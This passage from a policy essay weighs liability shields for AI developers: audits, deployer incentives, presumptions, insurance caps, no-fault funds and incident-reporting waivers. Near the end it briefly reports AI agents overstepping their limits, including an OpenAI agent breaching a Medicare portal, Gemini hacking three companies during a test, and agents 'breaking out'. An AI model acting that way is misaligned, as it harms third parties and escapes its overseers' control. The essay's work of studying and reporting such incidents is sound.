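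Outsiders still have to take much of METR's judgment on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help competitors move faster. METR was free to disclose the removal. Earlier terms, which applied to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), allowed Anthropic to block publication entirely, although it made no redactions.

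Anthropic also gained no legal protection from any of these reviews. If METR's approval had carried immunity from lawsuits, the company would have had more reason to limit what METR saw or to look for a friendlier reviewer. The reviews are good evidence that outsiders can correct a company's account when the company gives them access, but weaker evidence about how certification would work if a lot of money depended on the result.

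### Would a court know any better?

Supporters of safe harbors can reply, largely correctly, that courts have the same gaps in their knowledge and address them later and with less expertise. In the dosing case, a jury would hear rival experts argue about the same imperfect tests years after the injury, and a lawsuit over a catastrophe would come much too late. The PIP litigation also gives little reason to prefer judges, since the appeal court in Aix ruled for TÜV in 2015 and against it in 2021.

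But a court has an easier question to answer. The certifier had to think of newborns in advance, among the many other ways a dosing model could fail. The jury already knows that the model failed on a newborn, and only has to decide whether the developer should have tested for it. It can also see the engineer's memo, which an auditor at today's level might never see. Hindsight can make a remote risk look obvious, but in the PIP case the mismatch in the gel purchases could have been found before anyone sued.

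Lawsuits work a little like the repeat readings in Gujarat. They occasionally provide a second check, which gives the first auditor and the company a reason to be honest. The engineering colleges did this far better than lawsuits do, because they checked within days and had the right equipment. Regulators could arrange similar checks for AI, and Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. Without such a body, full immunity from lawsuits may remove the only second check that carries serious consequences for the developer.

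If courts can still hear the case, they can give a certificate as much weight as the audit behind it deserves. A recent test of the model version at issue, by an auditor the developer did not choose, should carry a lot of weight, but only for the kinds of failure it covered.

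## Do deployers take more care when developers are shielded?

An audit covers the developer's work, but many AI accidents also depend on what the deployer does. A hospital can check a model's answers, train its staff or stop using the model for some patients. If a legislature shields developers, deployers may have to pay for more of the harm, which could make them more careful. Something similar happened with small aircraft in the 1990s, although pilots differ from most AI deployers in important ways.

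### When both sides can prevent the harm

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to look for strokes in brain scans. If nobody takes precautions, missed strokes cause an average of $12 million of harm a year. For $1 million a year, the developer could retrain the model on more varied scans, which would halve the harm. For $2 million, the hospital could have radiologists read every scan again, which would halve whatever harm was left. Doing both is best, because $3 million of precautions and $3 million of remaining harm total $6 million. The total is $7 million with retraining alone and $8 million with second readings alone.

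If courts make each side pay for half the harm, the developer retrains the model because this saves it at least $1.5 million. The hospital does not order second readings because they would cost it $2 million and save it only $1.5 million.

The economists Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, set out the general problem. If a manufacturer pays a share s of a loss L and the product's owner bears the rest, a precaution is worth this much to each of them:

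manufacturer: s × L × (fall in the chance of an accident)

owner: (1 − s) × L × (fall in the chance of an accident)

Each side would have to bear the whole loss to have the right incentive, but they can't both bear all of it. Case-by-case review can in principle avoid this, because a court can excuse whichever side was careful. If the hospital owed the full $6 million whenever it alone had been careless, it would save money by paying for second readings. But the court would have to know which precautions were worth their cost.

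If the developer has immunity and the hospital must pay for all the harm, the hospital orders second readings and the developer stops retraining. The hospital takes more care, as supporters of a shield would hope, but the expected harm to patients is still $6 million, and the precautions cost $1 million more than before.

The hospital could improve on this by paying the developer to retrain the model. Retraining would save the hospital another $3 million and cost the developer $1 million, so both would gain from any price in between. The payment might be a higher fee for a safer model.

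The patient is not a party to such a bargain, so an injury affects the negotiations only through what the hospital or developer would owe. In some states each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, so the patient could bear the shielded developer's share. In that case the hospital would pay for retraining but not for second readings.

The table shows what happens under each rule, in millions of dollars a year. The totals include harm to patients.

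| Who pays for the harm | Precautions without a bargain | Total cost | Precautions with a bargain | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side shielded: each pays half | Retraining | 7 | Both | 6 |
| Developer shielded: hospital pays all | Second readings | 8 | Both | 6 |
| Developer shielded: hospital pays half, patients bear half | Second readings | 8 | Retraining | 7 |
| Hospital shielded: developer pays all | Retraining | 7 | Both | 6 |
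| Hospital shielded: developer pays half, patients bear half | Retraining | 7 | Retraining | 7 |
| Both shielded: patients bear all | None | 12 | None | 12 |

The original SB 813 would have come close to the last row, because it protected both developers and deployers. Shielding only the hospital looks harmless in this example if the developer can pay for second readings, though in practice the developer would struggle to check whether tired radiologists were really looking at the scans.

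### Old aircraft and their owners

Before 1994, people injured in small planes could sue the manufacturer no matter how old the plane was, and thousands of planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. By then, Cessna and Beech had stopped making small planes and Piper had gone bankrupt. Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended product liability claims against manufacturers over planes more than 18 years old with fewer than 20 seats. The owners of about two-thirds of the country's small planes immediately lost the right to sue.

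The act is an unusually good test of how owners respond to a shield. Normally a shield changes the behavior of both sides, and researchers can't easily separate the two effects. Here the manufacturers had designed and built the planes long before the act, so they could not respond by making those planes less safe.

Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used the age limit to estimate how the loss of liability affected accidents. The chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

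The 2008 working version put the fall at about 11%. It followed a sample of 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003 and compared those over 18 with younger ones, before and after the act, allowing for each plane's age, model and year of manufacture. A separate test of only the planes that turned 18 after 1994 found almost the same fall. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the act in 1987, the effect disappeared, so the age of 18 does not seem to matter by itself.

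Owners seem to have changed how they flew. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds from a low level. Total flying hours may have fallen too, but the estimate was too imprecise to confirm it.

Other precautions were harder to study because the records covered only planes that had been in accidents, and careful pilots have fewer accidents. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked separately at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, which should affect careful and careless pilots more evenly. In these accidents, pilots of planes without liability cover had become more likely to wear seat belts, to file a flight plan and to have had the plane inspected within the past year.

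The overall fall in accidents is more certain than some of the details. The working version found a clear drop only in minor accidents, and the researchers thought that drop, nearly 100%, was too large. The published version found declines in both minor and major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure, which are the accidents pilots can do most to prevent. The study also can't show whether manufacturers took less care over later designs, because no plane built after the act had turned 18 by 2003.

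Liability had also affected safety by keeping older planes in use. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) found that aircraft manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% from 1976 to 1986, which cut sales of new planes by 90% and left owners flying older ones. The paper estimated that the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Similarly, a hospital might keep using an outdated AI model if liability made better ones too expensive.

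### Would hospitals behave like pilots?

A pilot who loses the right to sue has an obvious reason to take more care, because the pilot is usually on the plane. When a hospital misses a stroke, the patient suffers the harm, so the hospital will take more care only if patients can sue it successfully or it would lose money in some other way. An employer that uses a biased hiring model has even less at stake if the applicants it rejects never find out why.

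Deployers also need some control over the danger. Pilots could stop flying at night, and a hospital could stop using a model on the scans it reads badly. But the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that all core safety work happens at the developer, which controls the training data and safety techniques. This claim seems too strong for a hospital with its own radiologists, but it is more convincing for a small business that uses a chatbot and has nobody to check the answers.

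Whether deployers take more care also depends on what they know about the risks. Helland and Tabarrok caution that aviation is heavily regulated and that plane owners have a lot of safety information, so customers in other industries might not respond the same way. For instance, a hospital that doesn't know which strokes the model tends to miss can't easily decide which scans to check.

The largest difference from the aircraft case is that AI developers can still change their products. If the developer in the stroke example had already retrained the model and could not undo it, shielding the developer would make the hospital add second readings, and the total cost would fall to $6 million without any bargain. This is roughly what happened with old planes. But developers still control most AI models, so a shield would also reduce their incentive to improve them. The closest equivalent to the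 aircraft law would be a shield for old models that customers have downloaded, since the developer can't update those copies.

### How customers' losses reach the developer

Tsoy models competing businesses, such as travel agencies, that buy a language model from one developer, and shows how prices can give the developer a reason to invest in safety even if nobody can sue it. In the main version, only the businesses suffer losses from accidents, through fines or damage to their reputations.

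The businesses will therefore pay more for a safer model, and the supplier's share of the gain depends on its bargaining power. Each business can also add its own safety training.

Suppose extra training would cost the supplier $3 million and save each of five travel agencies $1 million. If the supplier can collect half of each saving through a subscription fee, it earns only $2.5 million and does not do the training. With ten agencies it would earn $5 million and go ahead. Five agencies would still gain by sharing the cost, but each negotiates alone and has no reason to pay for its rivals' benefit. Tsoy suggests that a government subsidy to the supplier might help. A joint purchasing group could also work, if competition law allowed it.

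A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's profits. But competition also reduces those profits, which reduces how much money each business can gain from safety. Adding more businesses can therefore lower total safety investment at first. Once there are enough customers, the supplier's own investment becomes more profitable and the total rises again. When the supplier invests more, the businesses may cut back, but never by enough to make the total fall.

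In an extension, Tsoy moves some liability from the businesses to the supplier. If total liability stays the same, safety investment and everyone's profits don't change, and only the supplier's fees rise. This suggests that a shield for developers would do no harm if deployers took over all the liability, as in the second row of the stroke table when the two sides can bargain.

However, the result assumes that the supplier can bargain over each business's own safety work as well as the fee, which is difficult when neither side can check what the other does. The model also assumes that the businesses are identical, that AI doesn't let one of them drive out the others, and that everyone knows how far training reduces accidents. A hospital comparing two stroke models doesn't know this, and if it can't recognize the safer one, it won't pay extra for it.

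Free downloadable models weaken the supplier's incentive further. When businesses use these models, total safety investment is generally lower because no supplier is spreading the cost of training over many paying customers.

### The RISE Act and the White House framework

The RISE Act would have shielded developers but left doctors and other professionals liable to their clients, which makes it similar to the aircraft law. It would also have required developers to provide documents that gave hospitals some of the information plane owners have.

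Professionals are generally liable only if they were careless. Suppose a careful doctor relied on the published test results and the model still missed a stroke. The doctor might owe nothing and the developer would be immune, so the patient would bear the whole loss. The hospital would have little financial reason to pay for a model that made fewer such mistakes. Large hospital chains could probably still demand safer models, but a small practice would have to accept whatever the developer offered.

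The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, published on March 20, 2026, is a four-page set of recommendations to Congress. It says that states should not penalize developers for a "third party's unlawful conduct involving their models." Ball's plan would also have protected developers from liability for misuse, but only if they passed an audit. The framework would require nothing comparable. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* notes that the framework's only obligations for developers concern child safety.

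How much the recommendation would protect developers depends on how Congress worded it. States could still enforce general laws against AI developers to protect children and consumers and to prevent fraud, according to PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*. The law firm Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026) therefore describes the recommendation as less than full immunity, with unclear limits. It is unclear, for example, whether damages in a private lawsuit would count as a penalty.

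A user's conduct is also hard to separate from the product's design. Just Security objects that state law has long held manufacturers responsible for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, expects specific duties to survive, such as California's requirement that companion chatbots have a protocol for users in crisis. Developers could more easily challenge a broader duty to monitor users and adapt safeguards by arguing that it punishes them for what users did. States might then write only narrow rules, which could be clearer but would miss new dangers.

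Bills in the House would limit state law in other ways. The draft Great American AI Act would override state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that development covers whatever a developer does before deployment. The bill would probably still allow ordinary negligence suits, because negligence law is not specific to AI. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a July bill that would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier models.

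Shielding developers from liability for misuse would work best where the wrongdoer is a business that victims can find and sue. If a bank used a model to discriminate unlawfully between borrowers, it would remain liable and might pay for a fairer model. A criminal who uses a model to run scams is already ignoring the law and will not pay the developer for better safeguards. The victims have no contract with the developer either. They can take some care, such as by calling a relative back before sending money, but only the developer can make the model refuse to write the scam.

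## What arrangements lie between full immunity and open-ended review?

Legislators who distrust both immunity and ordinary trials can weaken the protection, withdraw it in some cases, or limit what developers owe and make them pay into a fund. Ball has suggested a few such compromises for the certification plan. Most preserve some of developers' incentive to prevent harm but make the safe harbor less certain, and so less attractive.

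### A presumption instead of immunity

In the earlier numerical example, expected harm is 100/(1 + x) million dollars when a developer spends x million on safety. With immunity at $4 million the developer stops there, although the next dollar would prevent about four dollars of harm. Suppose the certificate creates only a presumption of reasonable care, which a share r of victims can overcome. The developer's bill is then

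x + r × 100 / (1 + x)

Once the developer has spent $4 million on safety (x = 4), another dollar of safety work saves it 4r dollars, where r is the share of victims who can overcome the presumption. It therefore spends more only if r is over a quarter. If almost nobody can overcome the presumption, the developer stops at $4 million, as it would under immunity. If half of victims can, it spends about $6.1 million, and the total cost falls from $24 million to about $20.2 million.

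Whether plaintiffs can overcome the presumption therefore depends largely on what they can find out. The dosing family needs the engineer's memo, and a legislature could let plaintiffs see a developer's test records before the judge decides whether the presumption holds. Developers would then spend more defending against weak claims, as DuPont's ten years of winning jaw implant cases suggest. Judges could reduce the expense by limiting the search to records about the alleged fault. Nobody knows how many developers would turn down a presumption but accept immunity, and the mortgage data could not answer that question for lenders.

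### Exceptions for gross negligence and known dangers

Ball's plan already withdraws immunity for gross negligence, and Utah's cybersecurity law withdraws its defense from a business that ignored a threat it knew about. An exception for known dangers gives developers a reason to fix the faults they find, but it also makes looking for faults more expensive. The research project described earlier costs $1 million and has a one in five chance of finding a fault that would do $30 million of harm and cost $2 million to fix. An immune developer that finds the fault has to fix it to stay immune, so the project costs the developer $1.4 million on average and saves it nothing.

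Legislators could extend the exception to dangers the developer should have known about. If c is the chance that a court would find that the developer should have looked, skipping the project costs the developer c × 0.2 × $30 million, or c × $6 million, on average. The developer therefore runs the project if c exceeds about 23%. But asking what a company should have known is nearly the same as asking whether it was negligent, so this version leaves little of the immunity.

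One middle course is to grant immunity except in cases of gross negligence, but lawyers can allege gross negligence in almost any complaint. A statute could define it more narrowly, for instance as rejecting a precaution that an employee had recommended in a memo that estimated the risk. The dosing developer would lose its immunity under that definition. However, managers at other companies might then discourage engineers from writing such memos.

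### Protection only from punitive damages

A safe harbor can protect companies from punitive damages only, as Connecticut and Texas do for data breaches. An AI developer would then still have a financial reason to prevent harm, because it could still have to compensate the people it harmed. The main drawback is that courts seldom award punitive damages, so most companies would have little reason to seek certification.

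A safe harbor limited to punitive damages could also remove a useful remedy. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that extra damages can make up for the victims who never sue. If only half of victims sue, a developer expects to pay for half the harm and spends about 6.1 on safety in the numerical example. Doubling the damages brings its spending back to 9. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using punitive damages to deter disasters too large for any company to pay for. A court would impose them after a smaller accident that showed the developer had been risking such a disaster. The safe harbor would block this, so legislators who adopt one might exclude accidents that could easily have been catastrophic.

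### A ceiling on the harm that immunity covers

In one of Ball's softer variants, the immunity becomes a rebuttable presumption once the harm exceeds a certain size, so a certified developer still has a legal reason to prevent the worst accidents.

One practical difficulty, according to Ball, is that courts usually work out the amount of harm at the end of a case, while the judge needs to know at the start whether immunity applies. Suppose the ceiling is $500 million and a faulty model injures 200 people, each of whom loses $3 million. The total of $600 million exceeds the ceiling, but the first person to sue can prove only their own loss. Ball thinks the problem is probably solvable. A regulator could estimate the total soon after the accident.

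The more serious objection concerns companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. Ball argues that companies tend to ignore risks that would ruin them anyway, and so questions whether negligence law can prevent catastrophes at all. This is a fair criticism of relying on lawsuits alone, but it doesn't justify immunity above the ceiling. The largest technology companies could pay for a multibillion-dollar accident, and smaller ones could buy insurance.

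### Certificates that expire

If a certificate lapses after six months, or after any major change to the model, the developer must pay to have its current product certified again. In the earlier example of unpredictable courts, certification saved the developer $3 million, so the developer would accept one $1 million audit a year, but not four.

Lawmakers also have to decide when the certificate must be valid. If it must be valid when the injury happens, as in the March 2025 version of SB 813, the developer has to keep checking a model for as long as people use it. If it must be valid only at release, the developer gets more certainty but can neglect old versions. The first rule suits models that the developer runs on its own computers and can update or withdraw. The second is fairer for models that customers have downloaded, provided the developer still has to warn them about faults it discovers.

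A short grace period for safety fixes, like the year Ohio gives companies to comply when a cybersecurity framework changes, would keep developers from delaying urgent repairs in order to keep their certificates.

### Losing protection retroactively

Under Ball's other softer variant, a developer loses its immunity if the harm was bad enough for the certifier to revoke its certificate. The developer can't treat the certificate as permission to stop thinking about safety. But it also can't know whether it has immunity until after the accident, and a certifier makes that decision instead of a jury. A certifier might hesitate to revoke if that would bankrupt a customer, or revoke too readily under public pressure.

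A more predictable rule would cancel protection retroactively only when the developer deceived the certifier. Honest developers would keep their protection, and hiding a bad test result would become much riskier. Michigan's drug law had such an exception for companies that misled the FDA, but in *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories* (2004) a federal appeals court held that federal law prevented plaintiffs from using it unless the federal government itself had found fraud. An AI statute would need to specify who decides whether a developer lied, and let victims bring evidence to that body.

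### Caps with compulsory insurance

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors when one accident could ruin them. As of 2024, the operator of a large reactor had to buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly installments. With about 95 reactors, the total available is roughly $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to consider further help for victims. In the most serious accidents, the companies give up most of their legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

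Trout (2024) proposes a similar system for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a limit and would have to insure against them. Nobody else in the supply chain would be liable. Victims would know whom to sue, and insurers would have a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more.

An invented example shows how much the size of the cap matters. Five developers each buy $1 billion of insurance and promise up to $4 billion more if any of them causes a disaster. One accident can therefore draw on the responsible developer's insurance and all five promises, a total of $21 billion. Suppose one of the five is the earlier developer, worth $10 billion, which has a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in harm and could remove that risk for $300 million. The pool's expected payout for this risk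 is $210 million, so even the five developers acting together would save money by skipping the safeguard. It would be worth buying for the group only if the cap were at least $30 billion.

The pool also changes who bears the loss. The developer expected to lose $100 million on its own, but as a member it expects to pay $40 million under its promise and about $10 million in premiums, while its competitors bear the rest. It will therefore take less care unless the insurer or the other members require more. Reactor owners watch one another through an inspection body they founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. AI developers would probably find this harder, because they compete directly and guard their methods. An independent inspector who reported to the pool could check each developer without revealing its secrets to the others.

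Critics call the nuclear cap a subsidy, since the public bears the harm above it. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) estimated its value at more than $20 million per reactor per year after Congress raised the cap in 1988, while the Congressional Budget Office (2008) put it at about $600,000. The government could charge for the uncovered risk, but to set the fee it would need to estimate the probability of harm above the cap. Ball makes a related objection to AI insurance, that insurers avoid it because nobody can model the risks. Nuclear insurers also had almost no accident data in 1957, but they managed by forming pools and limiting how much they covered. This suggests that AI insurance could start small, though it would then do little about the largest disasters.

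### No-fault compensation funds

In a no-fault fund, companies pay a levy and injured people can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The US vaccine program, which Congress created in 1986, collects 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. People must claim from the program before they can sue a manufacturer, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design at all. The program presumes that a vaccine caused an injury if the injury is listed for that vaccine in an official table and appears within a set time.

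In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) argue for no-fault compensation when AI contributes to medical injuries. Patients may be unable to show whether the doctor, the hospital or the software was at fault, and a no-fault fund would pay them without that proof. The family in the dosing case could be paid within months, without needing the memo. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a compensation fund and compulsory insurance for robots.

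The fund weakens developers' incentive to prevent harm. Suppose ten identical developers share its costs equally and nobody can sue them. Each pays for only a tenth of the harm its own model causes, so in the numerical example it spends about 2.2 on safety and expected harm rises to about 32, compared with 10 under full liability. Vaccine makers still need the FDA's approval before they can sell a vaccine, whereas most AI developers need no such approval.

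The usual remedy is to charge each company according to its own record, as American workers' compensation does for larger employers. Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, estimated that workplace death rates would be more than a fifth higher without workers' compensation. The evidence on no-fault car insurance, which restricts lawsuits between drivers, is more mixed. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that no-fault laws increased traffic deaths in American states, while Loughran (2001) found no such effect. A developer's claims record would be a good basis for the levy when injuries are frequent, as with medical advice, but it contains no information about a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

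Causation would also remain a problem. A fund could easily establish that the dosing model approved an overdose, but a fraud victim might be unable to show that the thief used AI. A generous rule for such cases could leave the fund compensating victims of all fraud, whether or not AI was involved.

### Protection for reporting

Another arrangement protects companies that disclose a problem but does not excuse the harm it causes. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had such a policy, called the Audit Policy, since the 1990s. A company that finds its own violation must generally report it within 21 days, correct it within 60, prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. In return, the EPA waives the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was, or 75% of that part if the company found the violation without a systematic audit. The EPA can still collect whatever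 the company saved by breaking the rule. Repeat violations and those that cause serious actual harm do not qualify, and neighbors can still sue over pollution.

The reasoning behind such policies appears in *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000) by Pfaff and Sanchirico. A company has to look for a violation before it can fix one, and it may not look if regulators can use what it finds against it. Suppose an inspection costs $20,000 and has an even chance of finding a violation that costs $30,000 to fix. If the company doesn't look, the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering any violation and fining it $400,000, so ignorance costs an average of

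0.5 × 0.2 × 400,000 = $40,000

If the company looks, its own records raise the chance of a fine to 60%. Even if a prompt repair reduces the fine to $150,000, looking and repairing costs

20,000 + 0.5 × (30,000 + 0.6 × 150,000) = $80,000

So the company prefers not to know. If the regulator waives the fine for violations that the company reports and repairs, the cost falls to $35,000 and the company looks. The waiver has to depend on the repair, because if the regulator waived the fine for every reported violation, the company could look and report for $20,000 and leave the violation alone.

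Evidence from the EPA's policy is fairly encouraging. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that industrial plants that reported their own Clean Air Act violations later complied better and had better environmental performance than comparable plants. Regulators also inspected them less, which could have hidden some violations but would not so easily explain the better environmental performance. However, the plants volunteered, so some may have already decided to improve.

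Two other studies are less encouraging. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies disclosed were typically minor compared with those the EPA discovered itself, and often involved reporting or record-keeping. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that plants were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when they were under heavy surveillance, and less likely when they had poor compliance records. Protecting companies that report violations seems to work best when regulators keep inspecting them.

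### The White House and AI incidents

AI companies have often been slow to report accidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal. Google took nearly two months to acknowledge publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. No federal law clearly requires such reports. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. No breakout so far has clearly met the definition. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials did not think even the Hugging Face attack met the state's threshold.

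The White House first tried threats. In October 2026 its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly remedy any harm (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety.

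A month later, the task force changed its approach. At a November 12 meeting, its officials advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months so that AI companies would report serious security incidents. They argued that the agencies' old thresholds for taking action might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing information. This account comes from an anonymous official cited in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

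The administration's public statement was narrower. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a spokesperson said that members had discussed ways for providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. For AI developers, the statement mentioned only progress on national reporting standards. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026) noted that this was a discussion, not a new rule or legal protection. The distinction between infrastructure providers and AI developers matters because a bank that reports an attack is usually the victim, while a developer that reports a breakout may have caused it.

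Even under the broader version, federal agencies could waive only their own penalties. They can't cancel a state's lawsuit or a victim's claim by advising one another. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack four days after the meeting. This limit is sensible because it keeps the developer's reason to prevent harm, but a developer worried mainly about states, customers or investors would gain little by reporting. The official's account also lacked the EPA's main conditions, such as a deadline, a duty to repair the problem and an exclusion for serious harm. Without them, agencies could waive penalties for companies that report a fault but don't fix it.

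The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and for sharing information about cyber threats. It would not protect a developer that lost control of an AI agent. The act expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it.

Federal prosecutors will continue to judge companies individually. On December 3, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance that prosecutors will use to evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use "SI", the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence.

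### Matching the arrangement to the conditions

The table matches each condition to the arrangement it favors. Several conditions can apply at once. For example, if a startup with a fast-changing frontier model also could not pay for a disaster, it would need both a short-lived certificate and insurance. "Evidence" means that researchers have observed the relevant effect, in most cases outside AI.

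| Condition | Arrangement it favors | Evidence or theory alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on a safe practice that is easy to check | Immunity, limited to harm that the practice addresses | Evidence that immunity cuts wasteful care (military hospitals); theory alone that it would do so for AI |
| Experts do not agree on what is safe | Case-by-case review, with audits as evidence | Theory alone |
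| Products and dangers change quickly | A presumption that expires, with a grace period for safety fixes | Theory alone; METR measured the speed of change, not the effect of expiry |
| The developer could not pay for the harm | Compulsory safety minimum and insurance, with liability up to a high cap | Evidence that liability affects small companies less (medical devices); theory alone that insurance would make AI safer |
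| Certifiers are independent and someone rechecks their work | A strong presumption for the faults they tested | Evidence that such audits are more honest (Gujarat); theory alone on the presumption |
| Developers choose and pay certifiers, and nobody rechecks | Audit as evidence only, or no legal effect | Evidence that such certificates can be unreliable (Gujarat, TRUSTe) |
| A supplier has little control over safety | Early dismissal of claims against the supplier | Evidence that lawsuits drove suppliers away (implant materials) |
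| Injuries are frequent but fault is hard to prove | No-fault fund with levies based on each company's record | Evidence from workers' compensation; theory alone for AI |
| Companies can hide accidents | Lower penalties for companies that report and repair, with continued inspections | Evidence from the EPA's Audit Policy |
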